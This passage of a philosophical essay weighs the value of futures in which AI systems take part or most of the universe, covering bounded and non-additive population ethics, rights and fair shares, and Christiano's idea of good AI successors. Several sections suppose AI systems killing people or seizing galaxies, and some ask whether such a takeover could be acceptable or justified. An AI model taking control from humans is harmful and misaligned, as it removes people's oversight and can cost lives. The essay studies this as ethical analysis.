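Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view caps the value of the entire universe. On leading theories of cosmology, the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. It therefore very likely contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, so anything humanity does changes the total value only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the value humans add would be nearly proportional to the resources they use. Suppose aliens elsewhere already produce as much good as a thousand reachable universes could. By the formula above, a half share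 would then add barely more than half as much value as a full share, even if k were a single star system.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove that many theories on which value is not a simple sum start to behave like simple sums once there is a large enough "background population" that our choices don't affect. This population can include past animals on Earth, which has had life for roughly four billion years and in recent times has held trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals at any one moment. But the lives that half of the universe could support are unlikely to be a small addition to past animals alone. Tarsney and Thomas quote an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. Aliens, or something else on that scale, would have to supply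 most of the background.

The argument also works only for some curves. A stretch is short only relative to the distance over which the curve bends, and on some curves, such as f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), this distance stays the same however large the total becomes. On this exponential curve, a background of alien wellbeing shrinks the value of everything humans could add by the same factor. If k were one star system, half of the universe would therefore still achieve nearly all of what the whole could add. The hyperbolic tangent, which *Beyond Existential Risk* gives as an example of a bounded function, behaves the same way at high totals.

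But someone who uses such a curve to defend a half share also has to accept that human survival would hardly matter, because with k that low, flourishing aliens would already have brought the universe's value almost to its cap. Raising k until human survival mattered again would make the curve almost straight over the range that humans can affect.

### A cap on what humanity adds

The alternative is to cap the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making view, only what happens inside the bubble counts, however many other bubbles there are. Aliens then have no effect on the scores in the table, and a low cap does make half of the universe nearly as good as all of it.

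Views of this kind violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some. The dominant prospect seems obviously better. In the example below, distant alien worlds are equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and nobody on Earth knows which. Humanity has two plans, and the table gives the value of the whole universe under each.

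| Plan | Alien worlds are worth 10 | Alien worlds are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: humanity adds 10 in either case | 20 | 10 |
| Uneven: humanity adds 1 or 21 | 11 | 21 |

The uneven plan gives equal chances of a total value of 11 or 21, while the steady plan gives equal chances of 10 or 20, so the uneven plan is dominant. But if we apply f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/3) to what humanity adds, the steady plan scores 0.96 and the uneven plan averages 0.64, because the cap makes 21 hardly better than 10. As in this example, humans might well achieve less in a universe where aliens flourish, since nearby aliens would leave them fewer galaxies.

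Stochastic dominance is hard to give up because it is such a weak requirement. Tarsney (2018) proposes it as a general theory of decision in *Exceeding Expectations*, arguing that in the right conditions it captures most of what is plausible in maximising expected value while avoiding most of the pitfalls, such as the pursuit of extreme, improbable payoffs. People often adopt a bounded view to avoid those pitfalls, so they can't easily dismiss stochastic dominance as just a part of the theory they have rejected.

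A similar problem arises for individual philanthropists who pass up options with a higher expected value because they want to be fairly sure of making some difference themselves. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that this caution violates stochastic dominance and can also lead to what they call collective defeat, where everyone acts on the same kind of preference and the world is worse for it.

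The same could happen to civilisations. Suppose a thousand of them each choose between a sure 10 and an independent gamble with equal chances of yielding 1 or 21. If each applies the capped function to its own contribution, each takes the sure 10, and the total is 10,000. If they all gambled instead, the total would very probably be close to 11,000.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't be expressions of benevolence, which is a concern for how good the world is. They don't call the preferences immoral, since things other than benevolence may matter. Someone could defend a cap on humanity's contribution on similar grounds, as a kind of loyalty to the human project. But the cap would be a strange feature of a measure of how good the future is. A human and an alien who agreed completely about what makes a life good could disagree about which of two universes was better,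 because each would apply the cap to their own civilisation.

### Ten goods and one bad

Suppose we accept a low cap on humanity's contribution anyway. We still have to decide how it applies to a future that contains suffering as well as flourishing. Let g be the amount of good in the future and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each cancels out on a small scale. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the function:

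V = f(g − b)

Separate aggregation applies a function to each and then combines the results. If the same function applies to both,

V = f(g) − f(b)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad. With f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/3), the scores are as follows.

| Future | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.95 | 0.68 |
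| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The larger, flawed future is better if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap, and worse if we cap them separately. With separate caps, going from five units of good to ten adds only about 0.15, because the good is already close to its cap. The single unit of bad subtracts 0.28, because it is the first and so counts at nearly full weight.

This result has some merit. A second galaxy of happy people may add less to a future than the first did, but it is not clear why their happiness should make someone else's torment matter less. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation the more natural of the two methods, but it has severe consequences for a divided universe.

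### One star system of suffering

Suppose that one common-sense utopia gets halfway to the cap on good, and that one star system full of suffering gets halfway to an equal cap on bad. In future 2, humans fill their half of the universe with flourishing, which is worth almost 1. Somewhere in the other half, the AI systems run one star system's worth of miserable minds, perhaps without caring or even knowing that the minds are miserable. Then

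V < 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

and the future is no longer mostly-great. The suffering takes up one part in 10²² of the universe's resources. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of $400 trillion for global wealth, the same fraction of today's wealth would be about four millionths of a cent.

A lower cap makes this worse, because it lets a small amount of bad ruin the future just as it lets a small amount of good make the future excellent. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's invented scores, and a star system of suffering is as bad as that utopia is good, then one such star system lowers the value of future 2 to below 0.2.

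This objection applies even if humans don't share the universe with AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is a single civilisation that settles all 10²² star systems and goes wrong in one part in 10²². A human civilisation of that size would almost certainly contain more suffering than that, if only because free people sometimes hurt themselves and each other.

If good and bad are capped separately, it can even be better for humans to have less. Suppose every star system humans settle contains one unit of good and a millionth of a unit of bad. Apply f(x) = x / (x + 1) to the total of each, and subtract the bad from the good. One star system is then worth about 0.5, and a thousand are worth about 0.998. Beyond that, the good has almost reached its cap while the bad keeps adding up, so a million star systems are worth only about 0.5, and the whole reachable universe is worth almost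 nothing. On these assumptions, the best human share is a thousand star systems, with the rest left empty.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* finds separate aggregation implausible for another reason, which is that it is hard to say whether the units are moments, whole lives or entire galaxies. The choice matters a great deal in future 1. If the units are moments, every headache in a universe of happy people counts towards the bad, and the headaches could easily add up to many star systems' worth. If the units are whole lives and everyone's life is well worth living, nothing in the same universe counts towards the bad.

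### Netting and the tipping point

Under joint aggregation, a little suffering barely lowers the value of the future. If a tenth of the AI half were full of suffering as intense as the flourishing in the human half, subtracting it would still leave 4.5 × 10²¹ star systems' worth of flourishing, and future 2 would still be worth almost 1.

The drawback is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. They imagine a future with a million galaxies full of bad things, just enough galaxies full of good things to cancel them out, and a common-sense utopia around a single star. If a common-sense utopia alone would be a mostly-great future, this future is mostly great too, because everything else cancels out. Without that one star system, it would be no better than extinction.

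A half share is the clearest case of this. Suppose that the AI systems fill their entire half with suffering exactly as intense as the human half's flourishing. With f(x) = x / (x + 1) and star systems as the unit, the result depends on tiny differences between two enormous amounts:

- If humans hold ten more star systems than the AI systems do, the future is worth 0.91.
- If the two sides hold the same number, it is worth 0.
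- If humans hold ten fewer, and the function treats net bad as the mirror image of net good, it is worth −0.91.

It seems absurd that ten star systems could make the difference between a near-best future and one almost as far below extinction as the near-best future is above it, when 5 × 10²¹ star systems are full of misery in every case. A linear view has no such jump, because ten star systems are a trivial part of the total on both sides.

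The commenter who objected to separate aggregation suggests multiplying people's average wellbeing by a concave function of how many people there are. When the average is below zero, the total would instead fall in proportion to the number of people. One more happy star system in a vast universe barely changes the average or the number of people, so it doesn't abruptly change the total. Suppose that every occupied star system holds the same number of people, that each person's wellbeing is either 1 or −1, and that the concave function reaches its cap at a low number of people. If suffering fills a tenth of the AI half and the rest of that half is empty, future 2 is worth about 0.82. Its value falls to 0.33 if suffering fills half of the AI half, and to 0 if suffering fills all of it. Future 2 remains mostly-great as long as suffering fills less than a third of the AI half.

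One of the essay's authors agreed in reply that this version avoids scale tipping, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But this version still has to cap humanity's contribution, not the value of the whole universe, to avoid becoming linear in practice. The author also warned that it would probably favour extinction, a problem many bounded views share.

### Should badness have a limit too?

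Each of these methods needs some rule for very bad futures. If badness has a limit, a future that is already terrible can hardly become worse. Suppose, under separate aggregation, that a million star systems are full of suffering. With f(x) = x / (x + 1), they already account for all but a millionth of the possible badness. Slightly more than a millionth of a common-sense utopia, or happy lives for a little over a hundred thousand people, would then outweigh any amount of further suffering, even across the rest of the universe. The problem with joint aggregation with a lower limit is instead that, in a terrible future, it can favour an even chance of either vastly more suffering or just enough good to cancel out the existing suffering.

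*Beyond Existential Risk* uses an example called Common-sense Infernotopia to argue against a limit on how bad the future can be. In this future, all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. A technology could either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or make the inferno ten times as large. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the larger inferno is less than 10%. If badness had a limit that the smaller inferno almost reached, we could accept a much higher chance. The paper considers it at least fairly plausible that hellish futures become worse in proportion to their size, even though a happy society ten times as large doesn't seem close to ten times as good.

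But if there is a limit on how good a future can be and none on how bad, extinction can look attractive. If common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, and one star system full of suffering is about as bad as common-sense utopia is good, then the worst feasible future is about 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who puts the chance of that worst future above one in 10²² would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation, and nobody could responsibly claim to know that the chance is lower.

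For future 2, the threshold is about one in 5 × 10²¹, because only the AI half could become an inferno while humans use theirs well. Even the best use of the human half could not make up for a minute risk of this. Separate caps with no limit on badness have the same problem.

Two points weaken the case for extinction but don't remove it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that aliens might settle the galaxies if humans did not, and might be more likely to fill them with suffering. Human extinction may also fail to prevent the harm when AI systems are the danger. In future 6, for example, the AI systems could use the whole universe badly. This version of the bounded view implies that every civilisation that might cause great suffering should end, and human extinction alone doesn't guarantee that.

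### Why accept a cap at all?

Despite these problems, a low cap avoids the fanaticism of linear views. Baker adds that nothing has infinite value under a bounded function, so infinite payoffs cannot outweigh everything else. The size of the human share therefore still matters even if there is a small chance of infinite good.

A low cap also agrees with what most people would probably say about the reference futures. Few would describe a galaxy full of people who live well for billions of years as almost the same as extinction. Defenders of bounded value can point out that every theory of large populations conflicts with some firm conviction, and that the conviction that such a future is much better than extinction is among the firmest.

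Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to distrust this intuition. People's willingness to pay for charitable work is often insensitive to how much good the work does, so their intuitions about a future 10²² times larger may also be insensitive to its size. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare our ideas of utopia to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to believe life would be nearly perfect if only we had some particular thing, and then to want more once we have it. Common-sense utopia may look close to perfect because it is about as good a world as we can easily picture, but its inhabitants might see a great deal of room for improvement.

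The evidence about charity is somewhat persuasive, because it suggests a mistake in how people think about numbers. The treadmill argument is weaker. It gives a reason to expect that people in common-sense utopia would want more, but not that they would risk everything they had to get it. The scale measures willingness to take that risk, and people can see many ways to improve their lives without being tempted by a gamble that would probably kill them.

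### Which caps favour half of the universe

Future 2 most easily counts as a success on the version of the bounded view that caps the value humanity adds, sets that cap low, and subtracts bad from good before applying it. Half of the universe is then worth almost as much as all of it, unless suffering in the AI half nearly cancels out the good in the human half. The version based on average wellbeing gives a similar result if suffering fills less than a third of the AI half, but without a sudden drop in value as suffering increases. Both versions violate stochastic dominance, and both tend to make extinction preferable if badness has no limit.

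With a cap this low, however, the large size of the human share makes no difference. If one star system gets halfway to the cap, humans in future 3 also achieve almost all the possible value with their one galaxy, and another ten billion galaxies would add almost nothing. Calling future 2 a success and future 3 a catastrophe requires a much higher cap.

The table shows that if getting halfway to such a cap takes a tenth of the reachable universe, future 2 is worth 0.92 and future 3 is worth less than a billionth. Suffering also reduces value much less under this cap. Even under separate aggregation, future 2 stays above 0.5 as long as suffering takes up less than about 6% of the universe's resources.

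But the same cap makes common-sense utopia worth about 10⁻²¹. A 0.001% chance of the best future would still be about 10¹⁶ times as good as common-sense utopia and around 18,000 times as good as the human galaxy in future 3. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a cap high enough to tolerate some suffering no longer fits the intuitions about common-sense utopia that made people want a cap. Anyone who uses such a cap to defend a half share needs another reason why value should level off somewhere between one galaxy and ten billion galaxies.

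## What do views that do not simply add up wellbeing say?

Linear and bounded views both begin with the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Many people who would hate to see AI systems take the galaxies care about something else. Some care about the people alive now, who want to survive and live well. Others care that the human species continues, beyond what happens to any particular person. Both groups would join total utilitarians in opposing an AI system that killed everyone and then achieved nothing of value, so it is easy to miss how much they disagree about futures in which humans keep only part of the universe's resources.

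These views can disagree about whether to delay superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence would lead to future 3 if it arrived now, with everyone alive and well in one galaxy, and that waiting fifty years would lead to future 1 instead. A total utilitarian who expected nothing of value from the AI systems would wait, because waiting would multiply total wellbeing by 20 billion. Someone who cared about the species might also wait, but mainly if its future in a single galaxy seemed insecure. Someone who cared only about people now alive would have reason not to wait, because most of them would die during the delay and they would have had plenty in future 3.

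### People who already exist

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Strict versions count only people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide, so they give no reason to fill empty galaxies with happy people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people."

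Even a small share of the universe's resources would give each of eight billion people a lot. Each could have about thirty stars in future 3 and more than a galaxy in future 2. It is hard to see how most of them would use the extra resources.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reasons from the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well they have about 1,400, because medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. The launch then raises life expectancy as long as

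(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. About 170,000 people already die every day, so Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, not to Russian roulette.

This inequality depends on whether people live and does not include the size of the human share. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, plausibly even 100%, since misaligned systems might not kill everyone. His assumptions also let us estimate how the fifty-year wait would affect people now alive. With a constant risk of death and an average of 40 years left, about 29% of them would survive it. Average remaining life would fall from 1,400 years to about 430, in exchange for 20 billion times as many galaxies.

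Shorter delays can be worthwhile even for existing people. If the risk of death from AI starts at 50% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's formula puts the best delay at a little over nine years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. These figures assume that every extra year of life is equally valuable. Most people don't value life that way, and few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom finds that allowing for this makes longer delays attractive but doesn't radically change the results. He also stresses that his models leave out future generations and digital minds, and don't settle what policy should be.

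Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion, although they too judge outcomes by human welfare. They model a benevolent planner who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the risk of extinction. If there is a limit to how good life can be at any moment, however rich people become, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might forgo the technology if some risk remained. This conclusion can change only if wealth can keep improving life without limit, and even then the planner would give up a lot for safety. But they don't require humans to stay in charge. In their best scenario, AI has taken over the key decisions and uses its power to make human lives as good as possible.

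On a person-affecting view, futures 2 and 3 are successes if the people now alive share in them. Future 6 is a disaster because eight billion people die. If AI systems instead replaced humanity painlessly two centuries from now, and everyone alive today had already died, then on a strict person-affecting view there would be nothing to regret.

Few people can accept that. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, the strict view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version only gives existing people extra weight, but the weight would have to be enormous to keep the verdict on future 3 the same. If each existing person counted a thousand times as much as each possible one, eight billion existing people would count as much as eight trillion possible people, and a few hundred well-populated star systems could hold more than that.

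Another problem is that the view's implications depend on when it is applied. Before anyone creates digital minds, it gives no reason to create them. Once they exist, they count like everyone else, and each may be able to use far more than thirty stars. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. A division of the universe that was ideal for everyone before those minds existed could therefore look quite unfair once they do.

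### Averages and critical levels

On other views, it does matter who comes to exist, but a population's value isn't simply the sum of its wellbeing. An average view ranks populations by wellbeing per life. A critical-level view counts any life below its chosen level as a loss. On a variable-value view, a population's value depends on both its total and average wellbeing.

What these views imply depends on how well the digital minds live. Suppose a human galaxy contains 10 trillion people, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 80, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad. An AI galaxy contains 100 trillion digital minds, which take fewer resources to run, but each has a lifetime wellbeing of 15. The critical level is 20. The table gives totals in trillions of units.

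| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human galaxy | 800 | 80 | 600 |
| One human galaxy and one AI galaxy | 2,300 | 20.9 | 100 |
| One AI galaxy | 1,500 | 15 | −500 |

Adding the digital minds makes the population eleven times as large and almost triples its total wellbeing. It also lowers the critical-level value from 600 to 100, because each digital life falls 5 units short:

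100 × (15 − 20) = −500

All of the digital minds have lives worth living, and the world is still worse for containing them.

Future 2 has the same proportions as the second row, so it is better than extinction but worth only a sixth of what its human half would be worth alone. In future 3, one human galaxy has to make up for 20 billion AI galaxies, and the result is far worse than extinction. Future 6 is slightly worse still. With these numbers, humans need more than about 45% of the universe for the future to be better than nothing. But if the digital minds had a wellbeing of 25 instead of 15, each AI galaxy would be worth +500, nearly as much as a human one. If the AI systems had no wellbeing and created no one with wellbeing, they would not count as lives, and the future's value would be proportional to the human share.

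Whether a digital life falls above or below the critical level could depend on how long it lasts. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on a critical-level view. Digital lives could realistically be that short, since developers could run a digital mind for one task and then shut it down.

A critical level can imply that adding miserable people is better than adding happy ones. In the example, adding the 100 trillion mildly happy minds lowers the total by 500, while adding 5 trillion people in torment, with a wellbeing of −50 each, lowers it by only 350. Anyone who accepts the view and has to choose between the two must prefer the torment. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and most regard it as a serious objection.

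On an average view, if the AI systems feel nothing, humans could lose nearly all the galaxies without lowering the value of the future, because average wellbeing is 80 in futures 1, 2 and 3. If the AI systems fill their galaxies with minds whose wellbeing is 15, the average is 20.9 in future 2 and barely above 15 in future 3. If those minds were instead at 90, future 6 would be the best of the four, and every human galaxy would lower the average.

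This leaves out everyone who lives elsewhere or lived in the past. Let N be the number of those lives and b their average wellbeing. Adding n lives with an average of w changes the overall average by

(w − b) × n / (N + n)

This is the same curve as the bounded function x / (x + k), with N in place of k. If one galaxy's population greatly outnumbers the background, one galaxy raises the average nearly as much as the whole reachable universe would. If there are so many aliens that N is enormous, the curve is almost straight, and half of the universe is again worth about half as much as all of it. An average view therefore doesn't justify a small share any more reliably than a cap on the value of the whole universe does.

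The average view also gives strange results in bad worlds. If everyone had a wellbeing of −80, adding a galaxy of people at −70 would count as an improvement because it would raise the average, even though they would all suffer terribly. Variable-value views work like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, so they can have the same problem in futures with very large populations. They can avoid it by treating bad lives separately, for example by adding up their suffering instead of averaging it. On most variable-value views, a galaxy of people is already a very large population, so a future where humans have one galaxy and unfeeling machines have the rest would be almost as good as one where humans have the whole universe.

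### The species and its values

Someone can think humanity's survival matters even if nobody's wellbeing depends on it, much as people regret the death of a language that its last speakers had stopped using. On such a view, future 6 is a catastrophe even if the AI systems are very happy and humans died out in comfort. Future 3 is mostly a success, because a species living around billions of stars would survive an asteroid impact or the death of its sun, though its neighbours might still threaten it. The half share in future 2 would matter mainly if it made humans harder to dislodge.

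The verdict on future 3 is quite different if human values, rather than the human species, matter in themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that gives digital beings full rights, including the vote. The digital population grows faster than the human one, becomes a large majority and ends up controlling most of how society runs. If there is something distinctively important about human values, this society could lose almost everything worthwhile even if nobody dies. By the same standard, future 3 loses nearly everything worthwhile and future 2 loses half.

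Even then, the number of galaxies humans control is only a rough guide to how much of the universe is run according to human values. AI systems trained on human writing might follow some of those values in the galaxies they control. People might also change so much over a billion years that we would recognise little of what they cared about.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They consider several defences of favouring humans. One is that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. Another is that people may favour those with whom they have social ties. But a person may have closer ties to an AI assistant or colleague than to a stranger on another continent, so this defence would favour some AI systems over some humans.

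Shulman and Bostrom also observe that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and that our duties to a mind built very differently from ours may not be the same as our duties to other people. That reasoning doesn't apply to a digital copy of a human brain. They endorse testing any proposed arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever their minds run on. To pass this test, a species-centred view probably has to be a form of loyalty. Humans may then mourn future 3 as a loss for their side, but AI systems with the same attitude could celebrate it, and neither reaction would describe how good that future is from a neutral point of view.

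### Suffering first

Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. The most extreme versions give happiness no weight, while milder ones give it less weight than suffering. In the milder versions, whether people should settle the galaxies at all depends on how much more weight suffering gets.

Suppose that every galaxy humans settle contains 1,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Someone who thinks a unit of suffering is as bad as 10 units of happiness are good would value each galaxy at 990 and want humans to have all of them. Someone who thinks it is as bad as 2,000 units of happiness are good would value each galaxy at −1,000. To this person, future 1 is a disaster, 20 billion times as bad as settling one galaxy, even if nearly everyone in it is delighted to be alive.

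How much AI systems should get depends on how much suffering they would cause. If they felt nothing and created no minds that felt anything, both future 3 and future 6 would be better than future 1 on this person's view. The killing in future 6 would count against it, but it would be brief compared with the suffering across a settled universe. If the AI systems instead caused 3 units of suffering per galaxy and no happiness, each of their galaxies would be worth −6,000, and every galaxy humans took from them would be an improvement. A half share for humans would then be much better than a single galaxy, although an empty universe would be better than either.

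Even very careful civilisations could look bad at this scale. If humans let suffering take up only a millionth of their resources, it would fill the equivalent of 250,000 star systems in future 3 and 20,000 galaxies in future 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on some suffering-focused views, wide settlement of space might be a catastrophe however it is allocated, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Future 4 comes closest to that, with a happy society around the Sun and nothing elsewhere.

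If happiness can't make up for suffering, however, the painless end of all life is better than common-sense utopia, which contains a little suffering. Shulman and Bostrom describe a way to soften this conclusion. On some views, we have no duty to create happy beings for their own sake, but we do have a duty to keep the future's net wellbeing above zero, which could require a great many happy beings to offset the unhappy ones. They also think that people with very different values could agree to restrict technology that would produce extreme misery efficiently, even if that left humans somewhat worse off, since humanity doesn't need such misery to thrive.

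### How the division came about

On a rights-based view, how good future 2 is depends on how it came about as well as on who holds what. In one history, humans and AI systems negotiate a treaty, nobody dies, and each side settles its half. In another, the AI systems kill four billion people before they stop and leave the survivors half of the universe. The two futures could be identical from then on, but the mass killing makes the second a moral catastrophe, however well the survivors' descendants live. Likewise, the violent extinction in future 6 is a terrible wrong, but humanity would violate nobody's rights by freely choosing to have no more children.

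AI systems that took the other galaxies would have robbed someone only if someone else was entitled to them. Nobody owns a distant galaxy today. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider letting whoever arrives first claim a region. Under that rule, AI systems that outran humans would have stolen nothing, as long as they used no force or fraud. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider equal shares for everyone alive at the time. With eight billion people and 20 billion galaxies, each person would be entitled to two and a half galaxies, so the AI systems in future 3 would have stolen the galaxies they took. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a race could leave nearly everything to whoever was most willing to grab it, and that equal shares could go to people who had no use for them.

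If humans had a valid claim to the whole universe, many rights-based theories would let them keep it. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and prohibitions, often treat giving away your own property as generous but not required, and forbid taking other people's property to do more good. But AI systems may have rights too, and it may be wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its life and work. If humans kept all the galaxies by owning trillions of such beings, future 1 would be the unjust future, and AI systems that took half the universe might be escaping from slavery.

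Rights can explain why a forced division would be wrong, but they are much less useful for explaining what is lost in a peaceful one. If people fully understood the deal and signed away all but one galaxy, and the AI systems turned the rest into scrap, no one would have a complaint, because the people who might have lived there would never exist. It is also unclear how free such a choice could be, since humans negotiating with a superintelligence that could kill them may sign almost anything. Theories that base fair shares on bargaining don't solve this problem, because they give more to the powerful, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that they come very close to "might makes right".

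### Equal claims

An egalitarian might object to future 2 because humans have too much. Suppose digital minds outnumber people a thousand to one and each matters as much as a person. If humans hold half of the universe, each human has a thousand times the resources of each digital mind. Equal shares would leave humans with about 0.1% of the universe, or 20 million galaxies. The single galaxy in future 3 would be a fair share only if digital minds outnumbered humans by about 20 billion to one. In future 6, there is no inequality between humans and AI systems because the humans are gone. Since killing everyone on one side would achieve equality, equality can't be the only thing that matters.

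If resources are allocated by need, the human share could be smaller than headcounts suggest. Shulman and Bostrom describe an amount of energy that could sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, so it would support 120 times as much life if spent on digital minds. They also point out that economic pressure could lead owners to delete slightly outdated minds to make room for better ones. These minds would be mature and able to live for a very long time, but would probably die within days or weeks. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off would have reason to help them before helping a human who already expected to live another thousand years.

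Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets much more wellbeing out of resources than any human can. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises them for confusing individuals who have stronger claims than ours with large numbers of individuals whose ordinary claims add up. The distinction matters to egalitarians. If a mind gets a thousand times as much wellbeing from each unit of energy as a human does, it needs only a thousandth as much energy to be equally well off, so equal wellbeing would leave it with less than a human gets. But a thousand minds with ordinary needs are entitled to a thousand equal shares, so the threat to a large human share comes mostly from the number of minds.

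If each additional mind has its own claim to resources, any group can enlarge its share by copying itself. A basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds would soon run out, or fall below what a human needs to stay alive. Under majority rule, the group that copied itself fastest would also control taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom think we could limit copying without treating digital minds as inferior, because we would place the same limits on humans who could reproduce as easily. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would surely ration births or make parents pay a deposit. If people could duplicate themselves, the copies might have to share one vote.

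Inequality can also be a reason to object to a small human share. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future in which some people live short, natural lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful digital ones. If inequality is bad in itself, that future could be a moral catastrophe even if the people with short lives were content.

### The 0.01% compromise

Because digital minds might have very strong claims to resources, Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing them. The first gives humans everything, the second gives super-beneficiaries everything, and the third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider the third about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human perspective, the third might be more than 90% as desirable as the first, because advanced technology would make even a tiny fraction of the universe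 enormously valuable.

A 0.01% share is about 2 million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people now alive. That is plenty on a person-affecting view, and it gives the species ample room. It might still be an unfairly large share if digital minds were numerous enough. But the policy doesn't show that a total utilitarian should be happy with future 3. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the other 99.99% goes to beings who live extremely well, whereas the AI systems in future 3 have other aims. If those systems created nothing of value, the same division would lose 99.99% of the possible value on a linear view.

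Shulman and Bostrom think making the compromise last is harder than describing it. A small, slow human minority would have to keep its 0.01% for billions of years among minds that could easily take it. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the arrangement and would build the same wish into their successors. They note that we already protect some minorities at considerable expense, including the elderly and disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

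Many people would find it disturbing to design someone's wishes in this way, and would object if parents genetically engineered a child to be devoted to them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has no natural default, since every way of building a mind gives it some preferences. They add that a light concern for humans need not conflict with anything else the mind wants, whereas an engineered child might have deeper desires that the parents had suppressed. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about inner conflict, but it is less convincing to a digital mind that asks why its makers, who stood to gain 2 million galaxies, got to decide what it would find fair.

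## What is the AI systems' share worth?

In the share formula, V = s·h + (1 − s)·a, a could be well above 0 if the AI systems live good lives or pursue things worth pursuing, and below 0 if they cause suffering. Anyone who calls future 2 half lost is assuming that a is 0, so that the AI half is worth nothing.

### Successors we would be glad of

In 2018, Christiano gave two reasons we might welcome AI systems that spread through the universe and achieve their goals. They might be aligned, and so use the galaxies as people want, or they might have goals of their own that we would still be glad, on moral grounds, to see them achieve. He worked mostly on alignment but considered the second possibility a plausible "Plan B". If forced to guess, he thought it would recover about 25% of the expected value that humanity would lose by building misaligned AI, though more thought might move that figure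 down to 0% or above 90%.

On a scale where the future with aligned AI is worth 1, he guesses that a is 0.25 on average. That average could mean that every misaligned system is a quarter as good as an aligned one, or that one in four is just as good and the rest are worthless.

Christiano called an AI system a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. On the same scale, a good successor must lead to a future worth more than 0.9. Perhaps few misaligned systems would pass that test, but the AI systems' half of future 2 could be worth a great deal even if they failed it.

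He also warned against confusing an AI system that matters morally, perhaps because it can suffer, with one that wants good things. We can owe a mind decent treatment without owing it 10 billion galaxies, though people who argue for kindness to AI systems may come to feel that they should welcome whatever those systems choose to do. Christiano thinks an AI system's preferences matter much more for the far future than its own experiences, because its preferences determine what happens to everything it controls.

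Many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they do. Christiano suspects that these people are thinking of AI systems as children, and he finds it just as accurate to think of the systems as corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some garbled remnant of profit. It is far from obvious that this would have any moral value. He also expected that people would soon be able to optimise AI systems to seem sympathetic. A PepsiCo-like system could then seem more human than humans do, and anyone who objected to giving it the galaxies would look like a monster. He acknowledged that humans are also quite capable of being terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy.

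Christiano's own sympathy comes from the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth harm the people of Alpha Centauri, for much the same reasons he would hesitate to let one country harm another. If alignment is very hard, a good cosmic citizen might rather hand control to an alien AI than risk extinction. He would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same distribution of possible civilisations as we did.

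To show that at least some misaligned systems would be good successors, he described a plan he called completely insane. Humans would simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until a civilisation slightly less mature than ours appeared. They would then test whether that civilisation would hand over control of its world to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If it would, humans would give it the real world. If all the civilisations that pass such a test do the same, they exchange worlds and none of them has to take the 10% risk.

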